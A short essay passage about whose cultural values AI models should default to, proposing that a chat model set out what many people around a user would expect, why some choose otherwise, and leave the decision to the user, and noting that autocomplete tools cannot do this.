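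A believer in individual choice can answer that the same is true of novels, films and emigration. Democracies subsidise their own novelists but let adults read what they like, and it is hard to see why people should be less free in choosing advice about their fathers than in choosing a film. The objection about defaults is more serious. The best reply is to make the default an Overton answer rather than any one outlook. The model could tell the woman, as a fact about Vietnam, what many people around her would expect, explain why some daughters go anyway, ask what matters most to her, and leave the decision to her.

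This would work less well outside conversation. An autocomplete tool that suggests the next ten words of a wedding speech can't present three views of marriage first, and most people who press Tab will never have chosen whose customs it follows.
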